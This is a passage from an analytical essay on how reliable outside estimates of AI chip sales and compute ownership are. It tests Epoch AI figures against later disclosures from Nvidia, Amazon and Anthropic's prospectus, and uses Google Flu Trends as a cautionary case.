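The same problem affects estimates of who buys Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft provided 19% and Meta 9.3% of Nvidia's revenue through January 2025. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI converted Omdia's counts to revenue shares and got 18% for Microsoft and 8.4% for Meta, which appear to be close to Bloomberg's estimates.

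Epoch AI set the combined share of Omdia's five companies at 45% to be consistent with Bloomberg's figure. The two sources therefore support each other only on the companies' relative purchases. Microsoft bought about 2.2 times as much as Meta according to Omdia, and about twice as much according to Bloomberg. This is useful evidence about who bought more, but it doesn't confirm that Microsoft's share was close to 19%.

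Omdia is also the only source for how AMD's 2024 sales were divided among customers. It estimates that Meta bought about 50% of the units of AMD's main AI chip and Microsoft bought 30%. Epoch AI isn't confident in these shares and treats them as high-end estimates. If Omdia tends to overestimate Meta's purchases, its figures for Meta's AMD and Nvidia chips could both be too high.

SemiAnalysis has an even wider influence, because Epoch AI uses its work for Nvidia's prices, the timing of Amazon's Trainium2 deliveries and Huawei's output. Errors for different chipmakers may therefore not be independent. If the errors of every pair of chipmakers had a correlation of 0.5, the 13% error in the earlier example would become 17%. With five equal companies it would still be 15%, so spreading production more evenly would help much less than when errors are independent.

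A similar formula gives the value of several estimates of one quantity. If n equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, they contain as much information as this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five published figures with a correlation of 0.8 provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Five articles that all cite the same analyst should count as one estimate.

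Agreement between two estimates is much stronger evidence when their inputs are separate. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity in 2024, which implies 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI's figure of 1,454 watts comes from hardware specifications rather than a company's filing, so the agreement is good evidence for both.

Another of Epoch AI's checks is less convincing. Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. To check this, it multiplied CoreWeave's power capacity by the compute per megawatt at Stargate Abilene and got 734,000. But it used 590 MW as Abilene's IT power, which appears to be the facility power of four buildings. Their IT power was about 412 MW, and with that figure the check gives about 1.05 million. The check therefore doesn't support the estimate of 781,000, though the estimate may still be right because CoreWeave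 owns many older chips that provide less compute per megawatt.

### Testing how much one company matters

The simplest test is to recalculate a result without each company in turn. This leave-one-out table shows growth in quarterly compute sales between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, using the January vintage of Epoch AI's data.

| Company left out | That company's growth | Growth of the rest |
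|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.86-fold |
| Nvidia | 2.85-fold | 2.87-fold |
| Google | 4.36-fold | 2.63-fold |
| AMD | 1.20-fold | 3.09-fold |
| Huawei | 2.93-fold | 2.86-fold |
| Amazon | 2.93-fold | 2.85-fold |

Removing Nvidia hardly changes the result, even though Nvidia sold about 61% of the compute in both quarters, because it grew at almost the same rate as the other companies combined. Removing Google or AMD changes it more, because their growth was unusual. In the table, growth is also almost the same without Amazon, so the outdated Trainium2 figures aren't a serious problem here.

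The effect of leaving out a company depends on its starting share s, its growth g and the growth of the total G:

growth of the rest − G = s ÷ (1 − s) × (G − g)

If Nvidia had grown twofold and the other companies had grown as they did, total growth would have been 2.3-fold, while growth excluding Nvidia would still have been 2.87-fold. The total could still be right, but it would mostly reflect Nvidia's growth, so a researcher should report both numbers.

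Leave-one-out results can't detect an error that all the companies share. They can also reveal confidential data, because anyone who knows the total with and without Nvidia can subtract to get Nvidia's figure. That doesn't matter for public estimates, but it would for a body such as ERCOT, which promised Texas data centre developers confidentiality.

Another option is to estimate the largest companies' compute separately, using the best available method for each. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia's chips. It uses analysts' estimates and Nvidia's statements for the five largest cloud companies, filings for CoreWeave and data centre estimates for xAI. The five own about 60% of the compute from Nvidia's chips, and roughly a quarter belongs to companies that Epoch AI doesn't track individually, many of them smaller cloud companies.

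Epoch AI calculates the untracked quarter by subtraction, so errors for the largest companies carry over into the estimate for everyone else. If the five largest companies actually own 63% instead of 60%, the rest own 22% instead of 25%. A 5% error for the largest companies becomes a 12% error for the smaller ones, so the remainder is a poor basis for measuring how fast smaller cloud companies are growing.

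Reporting the median beside the total can show whether growth was widespread. In the example with A, B and C, the median company grew threefold and the total grew 2.8-fold. Among the five chipmakers, median growth was 2.93-fold. However, the median gives Huawei as much weight as Nvidia, and with only five companies it is one company's result. The median is more useful for data on thousands of firms, such as Ramp's, in which a few customers spend far more per employee than the median.

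### When concentration helps

Concentration can also make a total more accurate, because a researcher who measures the largest companies well has measured most of the total. Nvidia is the largest chipmaker and has the most informative accounts. Suppose the estimate for Nvidia has a standard error of 10% and the estimates for four other chipmakers each have a standard error of 30%. If Nvidia has 60% of the total, the others have 20, 10, 5 and 5%, and the errors are independent, the total has a standard error of 9%. If all five companies were the same size, it would be 12%.

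The same is true of ownership. If a researcher knew exactly how much compute the five largest owners had, and could estimate the other 29% only to within 30%, the error in the world total would be about 9%. Collecting reports from hundreds of small owners would improve the total less than one accurate disclosure from Google would. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore reasonably concentrates on major companies, even though it covers only a few of the world's owners.

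But such data are a poor guide to a typical owner. Suppose the 29% belongs to 500 companies. They would have about 11,600 H100e each, while the five largest owners would average 2.8 million. The average for all 505 would be about 40,000, which isn't close to the average for either group. Growth in the total can be just as unrepresentative. If the five largest owners tripled their compute while the other 500, or 99% of owners, added none, the total would grow 2.4-fold.

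## Testing the estimates against later disclosures

Companies sometimes publish a number that outsiders have already estimated. These later, more direct disclosures, called check figures, show how close the estimates were. Few exist for AI compute so far, and most are flawed as tests.

### What makes a test fair

A fair test compares the estimate as first published with a disclosed figure that the publisher did not use to make it. Both numbers must measure the same quantity on the same date.

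Most websites show only the latest vintage of an estimate, so a tester can easily use the wrong one. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In February, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's current methodology page includes a model based on the same kind of evidence as the January estimate, but it gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The current model's estimate is 36% too high and its interval contains the disclosed figure, whereas the January estimate was 79% too high. Epoch AI mentions its original estimate on the page, but many publishers would leave out an estimate they had replaced.

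Tests on revised data are still useful for judging how well a method works once its inputs are right.

### Scoring an estimate

Researchers usually measure errors in quantities that grow quickly on a logarithmic scale:

log error = ln(estimate ÷ check figure)

An estimate that is twice the check figure has a log error of +0.69, and one that is half of it has a log error of −0.69. The same two estimates have percentage errors of +100% and −50%, which differ in size. Small log errors are close to percentage errors.

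Interval coverage is the share of intervals that contain their check figures. (It is unrelated to a dataset's coverage.) If a publisher's 90% intervals are sound, about nine in ten should contain the check figure. But a publisher could achieve high interval coverage simply by making every interval enormous. The interval score prevents this by penalising width as well as misses. For a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, it is:

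score = ln(upper bound ÷ lower bound) + 20 × distance by which the interval misses

The distance is also measured in logarithms and is zero if the interval contains the check figure. Lower scores are better. The interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million Trainium2s contains the check figure of 1.4 million, so its score is its width, 0.73. An interval of 1.7 to 2.1 million would have a width of only 0.21, but it would miss the check figure by 0.19 and score 4.1.

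To justify the extra work, estimates should also be more accurate than a simple trend that extends the last known growth rate. A researcher can compare the two by dividing the estimates' average absolute log error by the trend's. A ratio below 1 means the estimates were more accurate.

Extrapolating the past trend can give an estimate that is hard to improve on. OpenAI's power capacity tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts in 2024. Another tripling would have given 1.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed about 1.9. The match is partly luck, because the 0.2 is rounded. Even if the 0.6 was exact, the unrounded trend could have given anything from about 1.4 to 2.4 gigawatts.

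The same method works badly for Anthropic's compute spending, which was $433 million in 2023 and about $2.4 billion in 2024. Continuing that growth gives nearly $14 billion for 2025, almost twice the true figure. A trend is also a fair comparison only if it uses figures that were available at the time, and in 2025 an analyst would have had to use press estimates for both starting figures.

### The checks so far

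The table compares early figures for Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic with what the companies later disclosed or, in Nvidia's case, had recently disclosed.

| Quantity | Early figure | Check figure | Log error | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper chips sold by October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +0.07 | Epoch AI adjusted its prices to fit the check figure |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −0.17 | Epoch AI knew the check figure when it published |
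| Amazon Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +0.58 | Amazon's date and definition are unclear |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | −0.02 | The early figure was the company's own projection |
| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | −0.08 | The definitions may differ |
| Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | −0.27 | The definitions do differ |
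| Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion | −0.01 | The early figure probably came from the company |

The smallest errors are in figures that leaked from the company to the press before official publication. These errors show that the leaks were accurate, but they are little evidence of how well outsiders can estimate something from indirect evidence. The Blackwell and Trainium2 rows are the most useful for judging that, and their errors are much larger.

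### Nvidia and a check that was used up

Checking only the total number of chips would have missed most of the error in Epoch AI's Nvidia estimates, because the model overestimates Hopper chips and underestimates Blackwell chips. Its combined total of 6.84 million is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. In H100e, the total is 7% too low (10.7 million instead of 11.6 million), because each Blackwell counts as 2.53.

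Rounding could explain the Hopper error, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but not the Blackwell error. Epoch AI's estimate corresponds to 5.1 million Blackwell dies, which would round to 5 million, while Jensen Huang gave the figure as 6 million.

It is less clear whether the true Blackwell figure falls outside Epoch AI's uncertainty interval. For the first quarter of 2025, the upper bound for the main Blackwell chip was 17% above the estimate. If the same margin applied to all Blackwells, the upper bound would be 2.97 million chips, just below the check figure of 3 million. But the 6 million dies behind that figure could be rounded up from 5.5 million, or 2.75 million chips, which would be well within the bound.

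Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hoppers and too little to Blackwells. At $28,000 each, the 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $8.4 billion. That money would buy about 227,000 Blackwells at $37,000 each, which would close half of the gap. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high, partly because it prices every chip as if it were sold in Nvidia's more expensive systems. With the Hopper revenue reassigned to Blackwells, prices about 8% lower would close the rest of the gap.

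The Hopper comparison is a weaker test than the Blackwell one, even though its error is smaller. Epoch AI chooses the price of a Hopper from a wide range of reports, so its estimate of $126 billion in Hopper revenue can give almost any plausible number of chips:

- At $25,000 each, Nvidia sold 5.0 million Hoppers.
- At $29,300 each, it sold 4.3 million.
- At $31,500 each, it sold 4.0 million.

After fixing its coding error in January 2026, Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly to fit the number of Hoppers Nvidia had disclosed. This was a sensible way to improve the estimate, because Nvidia's number is better evidence than press reports about prices. But Nvidia's number then became one of the model's inputs, so nobody can use it to test the model again.

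The error before the adjustment would have been a better test, but Epoch AI's changelog doesn't include it. Because the code is public, someone with the earlier prices could rerun the code and calculate that error. Publishers can avoid losing this information by recording the error before they change any assumptions.

Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper revenue is 26% higher than Huang's figure of $100 billion. Some of the gap could be rounding, and some could be revenue from servers or the L40. Epoch AI doubts that the L40 brought in close to $20 billion, and one analyst had forecast only $2 to $3 billion for 2023. The model therefore matches the number of chips better than it matches the revenue it uses to calculate that number.

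The Blackwell figure can still serve as a check, since Epoch AI didn't adjust its estimate to close the gap. However, it wasn't a blind test, because Huang made his statement in late 2025, before Epoch AI launched the dataset in January 2026. The next total that Nvidia discloses, perhaps for its Rubin chips, could provide a blind test if Epoch AI has already published an estimate for the same date.

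### Amazon's Trainium2 chips

The largest error in the table came from an attempt to estimate Amazon's total from two places. Epoch AI had good evidence about the data centres in Indiana and Mississippi that Amazon built for Anthropic. It now estimates that they held about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025, or 1.03 million together. To get Amazon's total, it had to guess what share of all Trainium2s was at those sites:

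total chips = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of all chips

If the sites had 1.03 million chips, they held 41% of Amazon's Trainium2s by Epoch AI's total of 2.5 million, or 74% by Amazon's total of 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate for the sites could therefore have been exactly right even if its total was 79% too high.

Its later model assumes that the sites held 70 to 85% of the Trainium2s that Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2s. Multiplying these ranges puts the sites' share of all Trainium2s between 42% and 77%. The true share was 74%, which is possible under these assumptions only if both percentages were near the top of their ranges.

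Some evidence had already suggested that the large sites held most of Amazon's Trainium2s. Amazon reported that its revenue from renting out the chips grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, about when those sites began operating. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside customer and used far more Trainium2s than Amazon itself.

Epoch AI may also have overestimated the number of chips at the sites. If the sites held 58% of all Trainium2s, the middle of both ranges, they had about 814,000 of the 1.4 million Amazon disclosed, 21% fewer than Epoch AI estimates. Amazon gave only a total, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

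A forecast based on manufacturing would have been much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times production in 2024, which makes the total for both years about 1.38 million, within 2% of Amazon's figure. But an accurate forecast is easy to find once the answer is known, and other analysts' forecasts may have been far off. Chips also reach Amazon some time after TSMC makes them.

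Amazon's figure is uncertain by perhaps 10%, but this is small compared with Epoch AI's error. That error was serious for anyone studying Amazon or Anthropic, but it had only a modest effect on the world total, because 1.1 million Trainium2s provide about 0.7 million H100e, or 5% of the 15 million that Epoch AI had estimated in January.

### What Anthropic's prospectus confirmed

A prospectus is a document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, was the first from an independent developer of leading AI models. The prospectus is a much stronger source than a press statement, because investors can sue over false figures. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the information is incomplete and may be revised, and the company filed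 a third amendment a week later.

Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reported the main figures for 2025 from a draft in late September. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, had total operating expenses of $12.65 billion, and brought in $4.59 billion in revenue.

The earlier figures came from an article in The Information, published near the end of 2025. It reported revenue of $4.5 billion, training costs of $4.1 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI inferred from the margin that running models for customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Adding this to the training costs gives $6.8 billion, 7% below the figure in the prospectus.

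The two spending totals may not cover the same things. Anthropic's figure includes "infrastructure", and training may not cover all of the company's other uses of compute, such as its employees' use of Claude. The separate figures for training and serving are even harder to check. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

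According to the prospectus, serving customers cost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, or 88% of revenue. For the 40% margin to be right for the whole year, Anthropic must have kept about half of its second-half revenue after serving costs. That is plausible, since it kept 85% in the first half of 2026.

The estimate of total expenses was much less accurate. Epoch AI added $4.5 billion of revenue to a projected loss of $5.2 billion to get $9.7 billion. But the loss was EBITDA, which excludes depreciation and some other costs that the prospectus includes. The projections were also Anthropic's "optimistic" ones.

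This error affects Epoch AI's breakdown of the spending, which implies that compute made up 70% of Anthropic's expenses, compared with 58% in the prospectus. Epoch AI calculated staff and other costs by subtraction and got $2.9 billion, 45% below the true remainder of $5.3 billion, although its compute estimate was only 7% too low.

### Anthropic's spending through 2024 and 2025

The prospectus also provides a check on figures for 2024. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that revenue grew by 1,089% in 2025, which means it was about $386 million in 2024. Compute spending roughly tripled, so it was about $2.4 billion in 2024.

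Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on compute at the end of 2024 and, from that, that it had 209,000 H100e. The filing allows a rough check of the spending rate. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic's compute costs were 251% of its revenue of $376 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. That is $944 million, or $3.8 billion a year, which approximates the rate in mid-February, the middle of the quarter. Spending grew 47% in the next quarter. If it had been growing at the same pace since the end of 2024, the rate then would have been about $3.1 billion a year. Interpolating from the 2024 total instead gives about $3.5 billion.

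Epoch AI's spending rate was therefore probably 3 to 15% too high. If the rental price it used was right, Anthropic had roughly 180,000 to 205,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The price can't be confirmed from the prospectus, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how many chips it uses or their power capacity.

The same approach works for the end of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute costs for January to September 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier, so they must have been $4.38 billion in the first nine months of 2025. That leaves $2.95 billion for the last quarter. The first quarter of 2026 comes to about $3.4 billion. Multiplying each quarter's costs by four and interpolating between the results gives a rate of $12.7 billion a year at the end of 2025.

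A calculation that assumed steady growth through 2025 gave about $14 billion, which was 10% too high. Correcting the error means that Anthropic paid 24% less per H100e than OpenAI, rather than 15% less, if Epoch AI's estimates of both companies' compute were right. A discount that large is still believable because Trainium2s are cheap, but it makes an overestimate of Anthropic's compute by Epoch AI slightly more likely.

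### Stated run rates and quarterly revenue

Anthropic's run rates looked so high that outsiders could reasonably wonder whether they were exaggerated. With the prospectus, outsiders can compare those run rates with revenue.

Comparing a run rate directly with quarterly revenue is misleading when a company grows this quickly, because quarterly revenue reflects the average pace of sales over the quarter. Anthropic's stated run rate was $30 billion around the end of March 2026, 59% above its annualized first-quarter revenue of $18.9 billion ($4.73 billion for the quarter). Anthropic reached that average pace around the middle of February, and its revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next.

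A better method multiplies each quarter's revenue by four, assigns the result to the middle of the quarter, and interpolates on a logarithmic scale. For the end of March 2026, halfway between the middles of two quarters, this is:

√($18.9 billion × $46.2 billion) = $29.6 billion

The table uses the same method for other dates. The run rates come from Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälyfirma Anthropic on ällistyttävässä kasvuvauhdissa* (2025), which cites Reuters, InterCapital and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

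| Date | Stated run rate | Rate implied by quarterly revenue | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | Nearly $1 billion | $1.1 billion | −0.09 |
| End of March 2025 | Over $2 billion | $2.2 billion | −0.08 |
| End of May 2025 | About $3 billion | $3.5 billion | −0.14 |
| End of December 2025 | $9 billion | $12.4 billion | −0.32 |
| Around the end of March 2026 | $30 billion | $29.6 billion | +0.01 |
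| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $49 billion | −0.05 |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | $64 billion | +0.02 |

The stated run rates match revenue well and were, if anything, slightly low. The largest difference, for December 2025, probably comes from the interpolation, which assumes that sales grew at a constant rate from November to February. Growth seems to have accelerated in the new year. The previous quarter's growth rate gives about $10 billion for the end of December, much closer to the stated $9 billion.

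These checks test only whether Anthropic's run rates agree with its own revenue. Both figures count sales through cloud partners in full. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, such sales made up 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting those fees would have reduced Anthropic's revenue from $16.3 billion to less than $13.6 billion.

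Run rates also can't show how long growth will last. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports an $81 billion run rate from the November filing, along with Anthropic's warning that growth may slow sharply. That rate is equivalent to about $20 billion a quarter. If revenue for October to December is well below that, either the month behind the run rate was unusually good or sales fell afterwards.

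### Estimating a quarter that the prospectus left blank

The original prospectus had no revenue figure for the third quarter of 2026, which gave outsiders a rare chance to make a nowcast and check it within days. The newsletter thezvi cited a press figure of $16.8 billion and pointed out that readers could work out the result from other numbers in the filing:

1. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months. Its revenue for those 12 months was therefore about $35.0 billion.
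2. Its revenue was $2.05 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.
3. Subtracting these leaves about $16.7 billion for the third quarter.

On 29 October, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimated the figure at about $16.9 billion. Four days later, Anthropic reported $16.96 billion.

This is close to an ideal test, because the estimates were public before the figure used to check them and used the same definition of revenue. Simply repeating the second quarter's 2.4-fold growth would have given $28 billion, which was far off. But the test was easy, since the filing already contained the answer in another form. Researchers who estimate chip sales from prices and profit margins rarely have such direct evidence.

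### How much a few checks prove

Even a perfect record on a few checks is weak evidence that intervals are sound. Suppose a publisher's 90% intervals contain the check figure in five cases out of five. If the intervals are as good as claimed and the cases are independent, the probability of this is:

0.9⁵ = 59%

If they really contain the truth only 60% of the time, it is:

0.6⁵ = 8%

Five hits out of five are about 7.6 times as likely if the intervals are sound as if they are very poor. The result hardly helps to rule out moderately poor intervals, because intervals that contain the truth 80% of the time would still get five out of five in 33% of cases.

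With 20 independent checks, a researcher could require that at least 16 of the disclosed values fall inside the estimated intervals. Intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time would pass this test 96% of the time, while intervals that contain it 60% of the time would pass only 5% of the time. Distinguishing a 90% rate from an 80% rate takes about 70 checks, if the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the problem and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Collecting that many checks would take many years at the rate companies have disclosed AI compute.

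The seven rows in the table of checks can't be used for such a test. Epoch AI describes its original Trainium2 total as a point estimate, and the press figures for Anthropic had no intervals. The rows also aren't independent, because both Nvidia estimates divide up the same revenue, and the figures for Anthropic's 2025 revenue and compute came from the same article.

The companies also decide which estimates can be checked. Nvidia has disclosed total sales of its chips, but Google hasn't for its TPUs. Estimates for Nvidia are probably among the most accurate, so an average error based mostly on Nvidia would understate the error in estimates for other companies.

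### Google Flu Trends

A nowcast can fit well for years and then go wrong. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors was for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measures this share from doctors' reports, but its figures came out one to two weeks late, while Google's could appear within about a day.

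Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) built the model by comparing 50 million common searches with the CDC's data and keeping the 45 that together fitted best. They then tested it on data they had held back. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, so it had passed a fair test by the usual standards.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google's flu model missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the normal flu season. Google revised the model, but the new estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. At one point in the winter of 2012 to 2013, they were more than double the CDC's figure.

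Part of the problem was the choice of searches. With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points to fit, some searches were bound to match by chance or because they peaked in the same season as flu. Google's researchers had to remove searches about high school basketball, for example. Google also kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably increased the number of flu searches even when flu itself hadn't increased.

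Comparison with a simple baseline would have revealed early that Google Flu Trends was failing. Lazer and colleagues found that a projection from the CDC's own delayed data had an average error 36% lower than Google's, and that combining the two gave an error 52% lower than Google's. The searches contained useful information, but Google's model performed worse on its own because it was not regularly corrected against the official figures.

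Estimates of AI compute could drift in a similar way, because they also depend on relationships that companies can change. Nvidia's average price per chip changes when it sells more of its chips in complete racks, and the number of chips per megawatt changes with each new generation, so a model that matched Hopper sales may not match Rubin sales.

Researchers can look for drift by recording log errors in order and checking for long runs of the same sign. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, five in a row will share a sign one time in 16, and eight in a row one time in 128. The publisher should record the error from each new disclosure before adjusting the model to fit it.
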